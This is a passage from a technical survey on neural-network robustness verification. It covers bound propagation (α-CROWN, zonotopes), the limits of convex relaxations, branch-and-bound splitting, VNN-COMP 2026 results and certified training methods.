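The rule for choosing α is a heuristic, since any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. Every intermediate bound is valid, so the search can stop at any time.

A neuron from an example network in Durand's thesis shows the benefit. Its input is

h = 4·ReLU(−4·x1 − x2) − 2·ReLU(−x1 + 2·x2).

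On the box of radius 1 around the origin, the two ReLUs have inputs between −5 and 5 and between −3 and 3. For a lower bound on h, the first ReLU takes its lower line and the second its upper line, so

h ≥ (1 − 16α)·x1 − (2 + 4α)·x2 − 3.

The usual rule sets α = 0, which gives a bound of −6, no better than IBP. Setting α = 1/16 removes the x1 term and raises the bound to −5.25. The true minimum is −4.5, and no choice of α closes the remaining gap, because it comes from the upper line, which is fixed.

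In the two-input network, the lower bound on f uses only upper lines, so α-CROWN can't improve on 3 − 3ε. The upper bound does depend on the slopes. It is 3, which is exact, when α = 0 for both neurons, and 3 + 2ε when α = 1. LeCates and Wu therefore optimise separate slopes for the lower and upper bounds.

According to Durand, α-CROWN sometimes gives tighter bounds than a linear program that uses the full triangles. This is possible because the slopes also affect the bounds on hidden neurons. Tighter values of l and u shrink the triangles and make some neurons stable. The optimiser may also loosen a hidden bound if that tightens the output bound, so Luna always keeps the tightest hidden bounds it has found.

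Choices like this one affect the bounds in practice. LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, an established implementation of α-CROWN, running both for 20 optimisation steps on benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition. On a benchmark of controller networks, the output intervals had an average width of 43.4 with Luna and 48.5 with auto_LiRPA. On most of the other benchmarks, the difference was below 3%. With a data-centre GPU, Luna bounded CIFAR-100 classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters in 13 seconds on average. These bounds may still be too loose to decide the property, and Luna's guarantees hold only up to floating-point rounding.

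Zonotopes offer another way to keep track of shared inputs. A zonotope represents each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of symbols e1, e2 and so on, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. Neurons that depend on the same input share its symbol, so cancellations survive. In the two-input network, z1 = εe1 + εe2 and z2 = εe1 − εe2. An unstable ReLU becomes a band between two parallel lines, and a new symbol represents the position within the band. Here the bands are

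y1 = z1/2 + ε/2 + (ε/2)e3 and y2 = z2/2 + ε/2 + (ε/2)e4.

Adding them cancels e2 and gives f ≥ 3 − 3ε. No backward pass is needed, but the number of symbols grows with every unstable neuron.

| Method | Lower bound on f | Upper bound on f | Proves f > 0 for |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 3 − 4ε | 3 | ε < 0.75 |
| Zonotope | 3 − 3ε | 3 + ε | ε < 1 |
| CROWN/DeepPoly | 3 − 3ε | 3 | ε < 1 |
| Linear program with triangles | 3 − 3ε | 3 | ε < 1 |
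| Exact range | 3 − 2ε | 3 | ε < 1.5 |

### What a larger radius does

A larger radius loosens linear bounds in two ways: more neurons become unstable, and the relaxation of each unstable neuron has a larger gap.

Consider a neuron in the first hidden layer whose input is c at the centre of the box. Over the box, its input ranges from c − ρ to c + ρ, where ρ = ε‖w‖₁. It is unstable when ρ exceeds |c|, and the formula for the largest gap then becomes

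(ρ² − c²)/(2ρ).

Suppose that c = 1 and ‖w‖₁ = 50. The neuron is stable up to ε = 0.02, and its relaxation is exact in that range. At ε = 0.03, ρ is 1.5 and the gap is about 0.42. At ε = 0.06, ρ is 3 and the gap is about 1.33, so doubling the radius more than triples the gap.

Across a layer, the total gap grows both because more neurons become unstable and because each unstable neuron's gap widens. If the neurons' values at the centre are spread evenly around zero and ρ is the same for all of them, the number of unstable neurons is proportional to ρ. Their average gap is ρ/3, so the sum of the gaps grows with ρ², and doubling the radius quadruples it. Once nearly every neuron is unstable, the sum grows only because the individual gaps widen. In the two-input network, both neurons have c = 0, so they are unstable however small the box is. Each gap is ε, and the loss in the lower bound is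 proportional to ε.

The number of inputs also matters, because ‖w‖₁ sums the absolute values of all the weights. Take a neuron with random, normally distributed weights that receives all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with a typical pixel value of 0.5. As the number of inputs grows, ρ grows in proportion to it, while the typical size of the neuron's value at the centre grows only with its square root. The probability that the neuron is unstable is about 27% at ε = 1/255, 51% at 2/255 and 99% at 8/255. A neuron in a convolutional layer that receives only a 3 × 3 patch in three colours has 27 inputs, and the probability that it is unstable at 8/255 is about 20%. Trained weights are not random, so these figures show only the direction and rough size of the effect.

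Depth loosens the bounds further because the gaps in one layer widen the computed intervals in the next. A verifier then has to treat some neurons there as unstable even though no input in the box switches them, and those neurons add gaps of their own.

Direct measurements are scarce. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) measured the share of unstable neurons, those whose bounds include zero, averaged over the examples in a dataset. They used a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a network with 100 hidden neurons on artificial data, in which each class lies on its own sphere in ten dimensions. They trained the networks with a linear relaxation and found more unstable neurons at larger radii. This fits the explanation above, but most of the experiments used Euclidean balls, although the trends with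 boxes were similar. The training also depended on the radius, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of enlarging the box for a fixed network.

*Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Training* (2019) lists IBP output intervals for networks with two outputs. The intervals average about 28 wide in five cases at ε = 0.05 and are about 50 wide in two cases at ε = 0.1, so the width grows almost in proportion to the radius. Without the exact output ranges, we cannot tell whether the bounds also became looser relative to them.

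When a box covers an operating range, linear bounds are often too loose to prove a property, even for a small network. Durand reports that linear relaxations alone fail to prove the standard properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

Durand notes that CROWN doesn't guarantee a tighter bound for a smaller box. For example, if the input to a single ReLU lies between −2 and 1, the usual rule sets α = 0, and the lower bound on its output is 0. If we shrink the range to between −0.5 and 1, the rule switches to α = 1 and the lower bound falls to −0.5. A tool that also keeps the IBP bound avoids the problem in this case. Durand adds that, in practice, cutting a box into smaller and smaller pieces eventually tightens CROWN's bounds.

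Smooth networks have no unstable neurons, but their bounds loosen with the radius too. Entesari and Fazlyab compare bounds that use different amounts of information about the network at the centre. Over a Euclidean ball, the simplest is the Lipschitz bound, f(c) + Lε. A second bound uses the actual gradient at the centre and a limit M on how fast the gradient changes:

f(c) + ‖∇f(c)‖₂ε + Mε²/2.

The second bound is tighter than the simplest when ε is below 2(L − ‖∇f(c)‖₂)/M. With L = 10, a gradient of length 2 and M = 40, this threshold is 0.4. At ε = 0.1, the second bound limits the output's rise to 0.4 and the simplest limits it to 1. At ε = 1, the second bound's limit is 22 and the simplest's is 10. A third bound also uses second derivatives and has an error term that grows as ε³. All three bounds are valid, so Entesari and Fazlyab take the smallest.

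### What relaxations can and cannot prove

Some of this looseness is unavoidable. Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that the triangle limits every method that relaxes one ReLU at a time, including IBP, DeepPoly and CROWN. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Baader and colleagues report that a substantial gap remained, on a wide range of networks, between the robustness that could be proved using the triangle and the robustness that could be refuted using attacks. The two-input network shows the barrier on a small scale, since the linear program with full triangles gives the same lower bound as CROWN.

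A relaxation may be loose on one network and tight on another that computes the same function, so how tight the bounds are depends partly on which network is used. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in *Universal approximation with certified networks* (2020) that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain, and any error δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function and has IBP bounds within δ of the function's true range on every box in the domain.

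Mirman and colleagues later proved that no ReLU network that computes |x| has exact IBP bounds on every interval. The obvious network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has the same problem as the two-input network. On the interval from −1 to 1, its two neurons reach their maximum of 1 at opposite ends, but IBP adds these maxima and gives an upper bound of 2 instead of 1.

Baader and colleagues extended the comparison to other relaxations. For functions of one variable made of straight pieces, they proved that IBP can be exact if the function never changes direction. They build such a function from ramps that rise between two points and are flat elsewhere. A ramp of height β between a and b is

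β − ReLU(β − β/(b − a)·ReLU(x − a)).

Over any interval, all the rising ramps reach their maximum at the same end, so adding their intervals loses nothing.

DeepPoly and the triangle can also be exact for convex functions of one variable, such as |x|. The upper lines for the two neurons above are x/2 + 1/2 and −x/2 + 1/2, which sum to 1.

This success does not extend to functions of two variables. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network computes max(x1, x2) in a way that makes the triangle relaxation exact on every box. This is surprising because the function is easy to bound by hand. It never decreases in either input, so its minimum over a box is at the corner where both inputs are smallest, and its maximum is at the corner where both are largest.

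The usual network for this function is x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the output is 1.5 instead of 1. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows how to tighten this bound by relaxing the ReLU together with all the inputs to its layer, which adds the constraint ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding x2 to both sides gives the exact bound of 1.

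Multi-neuron relaxations generalise this by enclosing several neurons in one convex set. In the two-input network, relaxing both ReLUs together gives y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + ε, whereas the separate lines gave x1 + 2ε. The lower bound becomes 3 − 2ε, which is exact.

Such relaxations take a lot of computation, and they too can fail to give exact bounds. Mao, Zhang and Vechev show this with a network on the box from −1 to 1 in both inputs. Its first layer has two neurons with outputs u1 and u2, and the rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1). The true minimum of the network's output over the box is 1. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the network's output would be 0. A method that passes only a convex set from one layer to the next therefore can't prove a lower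 bound above 0, however many neurons it treats together.

Treating several layers together limits the worst-case error only if the method covers the whole network. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, Mao, Zhang and Vechev construct a network on which a relaxation that treats that fraction together has an arbitrarily large error. Between the two halves of an example like the one above, they insert layers that pass their input through unchanged, until no group of layers spans both halves. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the error can be arbitrarily large relative to the true range, a ratio that scaling the output weights does not change. Unlike the NP-hardness results, this theorem does not assume P ≠ NP, and it applies however much computation the relaxation uses.

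They also prove that one can rewrite any network so that a multi-neuron relaxation is exact on a given region. The proof adds layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum on that region. This changes no output there, but it requires already knowing the minimum and maximum. The result is also weak evidence that multi-neuron relaxations are better, because the same clipping makes IBP exact on that region. This is consistent with the impossibility result for max(x1, x2), which concerns networks on which the relaxation is exact for every box, not just one. The exact bounds for the usual max network are better evidence, because that network needs no clipping.

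The positive and negative theorems are compatible. The 2020 theorem shows that for every function there is some network on which IBP is almost exact, but a verifier has to bound the particular network it is given. The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary training finds a network with tight bounds, or that such a network has a practical size.

Networks on which IBP is exact are also unusual. Mao, Müller and colleagues proved that IBP is exact for two layers without activation functions only if all the paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign. If the network has ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, one can freely choose only 19 of the 100 signs in the combined weight matrix. A random network is very unlikely to meet this condition.

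Training can bring a network closer to this state, and Durand cites results on image classifiers trained partly with interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP verified about 34% of test images as correct and robust. CROWN-IBP did no better, and an exact search that splits the problem into cases reached only about 35%. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the radius was 1/255, but IBP verified less than 1% of the images. CROWN-IBP verified about 23% and the search about 26%. So the network, as well as the radius, affects how loose the bounds are.

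## Splitting the problem until it is decided

When the bounds over a whole box are too loose to decide a property, a verifier can divide the problem into cases and bound each one separately. Each case covers fewer inputs or has fewer unstable neurons, so its bounds are usually tighter.

### The branch-and-bound loop

Branch and bound organises this as a loop. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original problem, and repeats four steps:

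1. Take a case from the list and bound the output over it.
2. If the bound proves the property there, close the case.
3. Otherwise, search the case for a counterexample, for instance with a gradient attack. If the search finds one, stop and return "falsified".
4. If the case is still undecided, split it into smaller cases that together cover it, and add them to the list.

The verifier returns "verified" once the list is empty, or "unknown" if time runs out first. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026), most modern verifiers combine splitting with bound propagation in this way.

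A verifier can split on neurons or on inputs. A neuron split creates one case in which the input to a chosen ReLU is at least 0 and another in which it is at most 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it no longer needs a relaxation. An input split cuts the input box into smaller boxes.

The two-input network f(x) = 3 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) shows the difference. On the box of radius ε = 1.2, the smallest value of f is 0.6, but CROWN's lower bound is 3 − 3ε = −0.6, so CROWN can't decide whether f(x) > 0 throughout the box. We call the inputs to the two ReLUs z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and split on z1 first.

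If z1 ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 2ε, so f ≥ 3 − 2ε = 0.6. This proves the case without splitting on z2. If z1 ≥ 0, CROWN's bound is still −0.6, so the verifier must also split on z2. With z2 ≤ 0, f equals 3 − x1 − x2, and with z2 ≥ 0 it equals 3 − 2·x1. Both are at least 3 − 2ε = 0.6 on the box. The proof therefore needs three cases, and the same three are enough for every ε below 1.5.

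Now cut the x2 axis into k equal pieces instead and use interval bounds. In a piece where x2 runs from a to a + 2ε/k, the first ReLU outputs at most ε + a + 2ε/k and the second at most ε − a. The two a's cancel, so every piece has the same bound:

f ≥ 3 − 2ε − 2ε/k.

At ε = 1.2, the interval lower bound with k pieces is 0.6 − 2.4/k. Four pieces give exactly 0, which isn't enough, and five give 0.12. CROWN's bounds are tighter and need only four pieces. The number of pieces needed grows as ε approaches the true limit of 1.5. With interval bounds, the proof takes 15 pieces at ε = 1.4 and 150 at ε = 1.49.

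The choice of axis also matters. Cutting x1 does not help with interval bounds, because both ReLUs still have an upper bound of 2ε in the piece that touches x1 = ε, however thin that piece is. Verifiers therefore use heuristics to choose their splits. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, describes one that quickly computes bounds for every possible split and picks the split with the tightest bounds.

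### When to split inputs and when to split neurons

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. It works with any activation function, and a smaller input box tightens the bounds on many neurons at once.

However, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten pieces per axis make 100,000 boxes for a network with five inputs and 10^3072 for one that classifies CIFAR-10 images. Even one cut per axis would make about 10^925 boxes for the CIFAR-10 network. A verifier can cut only some of the axes, but a few cuts achieve little. If a neuron gives equal weight to all 3,072 values, halving the range of one value narrows the neuron's interval by only about 0.016%.

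Image verifiers therefore usually split neurons. With n unstable neurons there are at most 2^n cases, regardless of the number of inputs. This limit is still enormous for most image classifiers, so the method works only if the bounds close most branches after a few splits. That is more likely when the box is small or training has produced a network with tight bounds.

Some tools use both kinds of split. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT splits the inputs of smaller networks and the ReLUs of larger ones.

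The cost of neuron splitting depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes. ReluSplitter, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, contains networks that its creators altered to make verification harder without changing any output. They did this by making stable neurons unstable. One way to do so uses the identity

z = t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z).

If a neuron's input z is always positive, its ReLU outputs z. The right-hand side also equals z, but it contains two unstable neurons for any t inside the range of z. The two best tools solved all 120 instances of this benchmark, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that never splits, solved 52.

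### Cuts that are not parallel to an axis

Splitting on a first-layer neuron also cuts the input region. In the two-input network, the lines z1 = 0 and z2 = 0 are the diagonals of the input square. Cutting along these diagonals proves the property with three cases at any radius below 1.5, whereas cutting along the x2 axis takes more and more thin strips.

Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, use this idea to improve input splitting. Their example is the usual network for the larger of two inputs, x + ReLU(y − x). The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, where linear bounds give 1.5. Suppose a verifier keeps halving the range of x and looks at the piece next to x = 1. After n halvings, the bound on that piece is

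1 + 1/(2^n + 1).

Ten halvings bring the upper bound down to about 1.001, but it never reaches 1, because the output can equal 1 and this leaves no margin. Cuts along the axes would eventually prove that the output stays below 1.01.

A single cut along the line y = x is enough to prove the original property. The output is y on one side and x on the other, and neither exceeds 1. But the two halves are triangles, and the bounding method requires a box. Hjort and Rezine therefore switch to rotated coordinates, one proportional to y − x and the other to y + x, and enclose each triangle in a box in these coordinates. They find the sides of each box with a small linear program.

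The rotated box is larger than the triangle, and the bound over it is still 1.5. But analyzing this box also determines the sign of y − x, and therefore whether the ReLU is active. With the ReLU fixed in that state, the verifier repeats the analysis in the original coordinates and gets the exact bound of 1.

Neurons in deeper layers are harder to handle because the boundary between inputs that activate such a neuron and inputs that don't can bend. The method bounds the neuron's input below and above by linear functions of the network's inputs. This gives up to three cases: where the lower bound is at least 0, the neuron is active; where the upper bound is at most 0, it is inactive; and elsewhere it is still undecided.

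Hjort and Rezine compared their tool, DCut, with ReluVal, an established verifier that splits only along the input axes. On the five-input ACAS Xu networks, DCut needed up to 100 times fewer splits. Each DCut split requires solving several linear programs, so the reduction in time may be smaller. These programs have one variable per input, so they are small for a controller but large for an image classifier. Hjort and Rezine note that their procedure does not always terminate.

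### Carrying the splits into the bounds

Splitting on a ReLU neuron with input z divides the box into a part where z ≥ 0 and a part where z ≤ 0, and these parts are generally not boxes. If a verifier makes the ReLU linear but still takes the worst case over the whole box, it may use an input outside the part being checked.

When both neurons in the two-input network are active, f = 3 − 2·x1. Over the whole box of radius 1.2, the largest value of this expression is 5.4, at x1 = −1.2. But both neurons can be active only if x1 is at least 0, so the true maximum in this case is 3. No neurons are left to split, so neuron splitting can't tighten the upper bound of 5.4.

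β-CROWN solves this problem with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. Where z ≥ 0, the product βz is never negative, so we can add it to an upper bound or subtract it from a lower bound and the result remains valid. In the example, the upper bound becomes

3 − 2·x1 + β1·z1 + β2·z2.

Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, setting both multipliers to 1 leaves exactly 3. The new expression is linear, so the verifier can still use the simple formula for its worst case over a box. The verifier uses gradient steps to adjust the multipliers and the slopes α of the ReLU relaxations together. For a deeper neuron, the verifier adds the term when the backward pass reaches that neuron's layer.

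This approach needs no linear program, and a GPU can bound many cases in parallel. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, is based on it. With the multipliers, splitting can in principle decide every instance of a ReLU network, because once a case fixes each neuron as active or inactive, the network is linear there and the best multipliers give the exact bound.

Mixed-integer encoding represents the same cases with its variable b for each neuron (0 for active, 1 for inactive) but leaves the search to a general-purpose solver. The solver starts by allowing b to take any value between 0 and 1. If the neuron's input z lies between −L and U, the constraints y ≤ U(1 − b) and y − z ≤ Lb then combine to

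y ≤ U(z + L)/(U + L),

which is the upper side of the triangle relaxation. The solver tightens the result by fixing some of the b's to 0 or 1, so it too performs branch and bound.

A mixed-integer solver works with linear programs that contain every neuron. These can give tighter bounds than a single backward pass but take much longer to solve on a large network. α,β-CROWN uses the mixed-integer encoding only for smaller networks, and first runs α-CROWN to find tight values for L and U.

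Cutting planes are extra linear inequalities that remove part of the relaxation without excluding any behaviour of the real network. For the two-input network, the joint constraint y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + ε on the ReLU outputs makes the lower bound exact, so the proof needs no splits. A bound propagator can include a cut the same way it includes a split, by giving it its own multiplier.

Finding useful cuts is the hard part. One method in α,β-CROWN derives them from branches the search has already closed. Suppose b1 and b2 each equal 1 when their neuron is inactive. If the case with both neurons inactive contains no counterexample, the verifier can add the constraint b1 + b2 ≤ 1. This constraint excludes that case and fractional values such as b1 = b2 = 0.9, which the relaxation would otherwise allow.

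### Reusing conflicts across radii

To find the largest radius at which a network is robust, an engineer usually runs the verifier at a series of radii. Most verifiers start each run from scratch, even though the network and the centre of the box stay the same.

Elsaleh and colleagues avoid repeating part of this work. When the verifier shows that a case contains no counterexample, their method records the combination of neuron signs that defined the case, which they call a conflict. The method can reuse a conflict in any smaller box inside the original one, because if no counterexample in the original box has that combination of signs, none in the smaller box does either.

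Suppose the two-input network is first tested at ε = 1.6, where the property fails. Before finding the counterexample, the verifier may have ruled out the case where both neurons are inactive, because f is 3 there. It can then skip that case at ε = 1.4. Once a branch makes the first neuron inactive, any counterexample in that branch must have the second neuron active. A SAT solver, a program for problems with true-or-false variables, makes these deductions and checks each branch against the recorded conflicts.

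Conflicts carry over only from larger boxes to smaller ones. If the search tries radii of 1.6, 1.2 and 1.4 in that order, the run at 1.4 can use conflicts from 1.6 but not from 1.2. If the verifier proves the property at some radius, the property also holds at every smaller radius, so those need no further runs. The useful conflicts in a radius search therefore come from larger boxes on which the verifier found a counterexample or ran out of time.

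Elsaleh and colleagues added their method to the Marabou verifier and tested it on three tasks: searching for the robust radius, splitting the input region, and finding a small set of input features that is enough to determine a prediction. The largest speed-up was 1.9 times, which is useful for running many related queries but small compared with the exponential growth in the number of cases.

### Results on images in the 2026 competition

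Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026. The organisers ran them on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chose between machines with and without a GPU. Whoever proposed a benchmark set a time limit for each instance, and the limits in one benchmark could total at most six hours. The best tool on each benchmark scored 100, and the others received a proportion of that. The main track had 24 benchmarks, so the maximum score was 2,400.

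α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. The fifth tool, NNV, scored 1,150. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it also combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU. The ranking covers controllers, text classifiers and other networks as well as image classifiers.

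These scores may be better than an ordinary user would achieve, because the developers see the benchmarks in advance and can adjust their tools to them. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed several of the benchmarks, including those for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

König instead ran eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, at a radius of 0.012, or about 3/255. On the CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs, at least one of the three GPU tools solved 2,364 of 2,500 instances, but only 1,048 were solved by all three. Solving an instance means either proving robustness or finding a violation, and only 102 of the 2,364 were proofs. König concludes that the best verifiers complement each other, so a user may gain from running several. The tools date from about 2021 and 2022, so these results don't describe current versions.

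The table gives the best tool's results on five image benchmarks from 2026. "Solved" again means verified or falsified. The last column gives the results for SuperSimple, which used an attack followed by CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. A dash means the results do not list SuperSimple.

| Benchmark | Instances | Verified | Falsified | Solved by best tool | Solved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
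| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80.0% | 16.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 39 | 89.0% | 17.5% |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 63.3% | 18.3% |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80.0% | – |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% | – |

α,β-CROWN was best on four of the five benchmarks. Vibecheck was best on the fifth, TinyImageNet, where it finished one instance ahead of α,β-CROWN. On the first three benchmarks, SuperSimple found nearly as many counterexamples as the best tool but proved no properties. A simple attack was therefore enough to find almost all the counterexamples there, but the proofs came from splitting and the other refinements.

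For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, part of this difference arises because the proposers left out images that plain CROWN could verify. The share solved would probably be higher on a random sample of images. Each instance had a time limit of 100 seconds. Ladner and colleagues do not state the radii for these two benchmarks, so the results don't show how large a box the tools can handle.

The traffic-sign benchmark uses radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 steps of an 8-bit pixel value. It tests three images per radius on each of three networks, and tools have up to 480 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN falsified 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool verified any. The other nine could be robust or have counterexamples that nobody found.

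The lack of proofs is probably due in part to the networks being binarized, which means that most of their weights and activations can only be −1 or 1. A binarized neuron's output jumps from one value to the other when its input changes sign. If the sign is uncertain, the bounds on the output must include both values, however small the box is.

VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN verified all 18 of its instances, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. The specifications range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every input value, and a box that changes only one colour pixel has at most three dimensions. The network's size is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of the proof, and the result is not clear evidence that verification now scales to large networks and high-dimensional boxes.

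Ladner and colleagues do not report how many of the 18 specifications are of each kind, or what radii they use. At least one specification perturbs all the inputs, so α,β-CROWN verified a full-dimensional box, but this does not show that it could do so at a common radius such as 1/255.

One benchmark clearly states its radius as 1/255 and uses two small vision transformers, which are image classifiers with more complicated nonlinear functions than the ReLU. α,β-CROWN verified 123 of its 200 instances, while a tool called ACT reported all 200 as verified. The benchmark's proposers had removed almost every instance with a known counterexample, so a tool would rarely lose points here for a wrong "verified". ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

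The 63.3% on the challenging certified training benchmark comes from a deliberately difficult sample. The benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on 10,000 test images for each of six networks. From each network's results, he then drew two instances that took at most 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out. Timeouts made up 30% of the sample, compared with 5% of the original 60,000 instances. The competition also allowed less time, about six minutes per instance on average.

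The original runs better show how often branch and bound fails on these networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 6.6% of the instances timed out for the standard network and 14.3% for a wider one. At 8/255, only about 1.3% timed out for either type, even though the box is four times as wide. Each network was trained for its own radius, so training as well as box size affects how often the search finishes.

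## Training networks that can be verified at larger radii

How a network is trained strongly affects how easily a verifier can prove it robust. Certified training therefore computes a verifier's bounds at every training step and adjusts the weights to improve them. Researchers evaluate the resulting network by its standard accuracy, which is the share of test images it classifies correctly, and its certified accuracy, which is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a given radius.

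### Why robust networks can be hard to verify

Ordinary training minimizes the loss only at the training images, not across the box around each one. Adversarial training improves on this by attacking the network at every training step and training it on the altered image, x_adv. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that increase the loss and moves back into the box whenever a step leaves it. The loss at x_adv is only a lower bound on the worst loss in the box, because a stronger attack might find a higher loss.

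Networks trained this way resist attacks well, but verifiers can certify almost none of their predictions. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports one trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. It classified 88.2% of test images correctly, and 73.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. A branch-and-bound verifier, given up to 600 seconds per image, certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images at this radius and none at 8/255.

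The two-input network f(x) = 3 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) shows how this can happen. Suppose f is the right class's lead over the only other class, and compare it with

g(x) = 3 − 2·ReLU(x1).

Both f and g have a minimum of 1 on the box of radius 1, so a perfect attack gives them the same loss, and adversarial training doesn't favor g. But g is much easier to verify, because interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a lower bound of 1 for g and −1 for f.

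In this example, f and g agree wherever |x1| is at least as large as |x2|, but elsewhere f depends on x2 and g doesn't. If x2 contained information about the class, replacing f with g to make verification easier could also make the classifier less accurate.

### Training on interval bounds

Gowal and colleagues introduced IBP training in 2018. For each training image, the method computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each other class. It then calculates the usual classification loss as if those bounds were the actual leads. The result, L_ver, is at least as large as the largest loss anywhere in the box.

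Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, give the full loss as

κ·L(f(x), y) + (1 − κ)·L_ver(f(x), y),

where L(f(x), y) is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image x with label y. Training starts with κ = 1 and lowers it to 0, while the radius rises to its final value. In the original method this ramp-up took hundreds of passes through the training data.

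With two classes, a lead of m gives a cross-entropy loss of ln(1 + e^(−m)). At the centre of the box, f has a lead of 3 and a loss of 0.05. At radius 0.1, IBP guarantees a lead of 2.6, so L_ver is 0.07. At radius 1, the guaranteed lead falls to −1 and L_ver rises to 1.31.

In a deep network with random weights, the intervals are far looser than this. If training began at the full radius, L_ver would mostly measure that looseness. Shrinking all the weights would quickly tighten the intervals, but would also erase the differences between the classes. Increasing the radius gradually lets the network learn to classify first. Kaulen and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues later shortened the ramp-up with batch normalisation, a special initialisation and an extra regularisation term.

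### Why looser bounds can train better

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) states that training with linear relaxations consistently does worse than training with IBP, even though tighter bounds should give a better estimate of the worst loss. It cites Jovanović and colleagues, who attribute this paradox to tighter relaxations making the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise.

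CROWN's usual rule for an unstable ReLU can make the lower bound on the neuron's output discontinuous in the weights. If a small change to the weights moves the lower end of the neuron's input range from −1.01 to −0.99 while the upper end stays at 1, the rule switches slopes and the bound drops from 0 to −0.99. The gradient just before the switch does not reflect this jump. IBP's lower bound is 0 in both cases and changes continuously with the weights.

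Mao and colleagues, cited by Melis and colleagues, found that IBP training also makes interval bounds tighter relative to the network's real output range, while training without IBP does not. Loose bounds at the start of IBP training are therefore weak evidence that the bounds will be loose at the end.

This explanation concerns optimisation, so a better optimiser could reverse the ranking. De Palma notes that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, and that researchers have recently tried to make them easier to train.

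### Mixing attacks with bounds

Training with IBP alone tends to restrict the network too much, because it penalises looseness in the bounds as if it were a real violation. Newer methods reduce this penalty by combining IBP with an adversarial attack.

SABR computes interval bounds over only a small box inside the full one. It uses an attack to position the small box, and a parameter τ sets its size as a fraction of the full box. For f at radius 1, the attack ends on the edge x1 = 1. With τ = 0.2, the small box covers x1 from 0.6 to 1. IBP then gives a lead of 0.6, compared with −1 over the whole box and a true minimum of 1. SABR also shrinks the interval bounds further by multiplying them by a constant below 1 before each activation.

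MTL-IBP leaves the box alone and averages two losses:

α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv,

where L_adv is the loss at x_adv. With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is IBP training. For f at radius 1 and α = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 1.31 + 0.9 × 0.31, or about 0.41. For g it is 0.31. The mixed loss still favours the network that is easier to verify, but by much less than pure IBP. A close relative, CC-IBP, averages the leads themselves and then computes one loss from the result.

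These mixed losses are not upper bounds on the worst loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. This doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately. But verification takes more computation, since networks trained with mixed losses usually need branch and bound, while those trained with pure IBP can often be certified with IBP alone.

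Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a second network with the same architecture that has already been adversarially trained. The teacher has good accuracy, though verifiers can't certify it. De Palma's CC-Dist adds a loss term to CC-IBP that pulls the activations before the student's last layer towards the teacher's. This term combines the student's activations under attack with their interval bounds, using the same α as the main loss.

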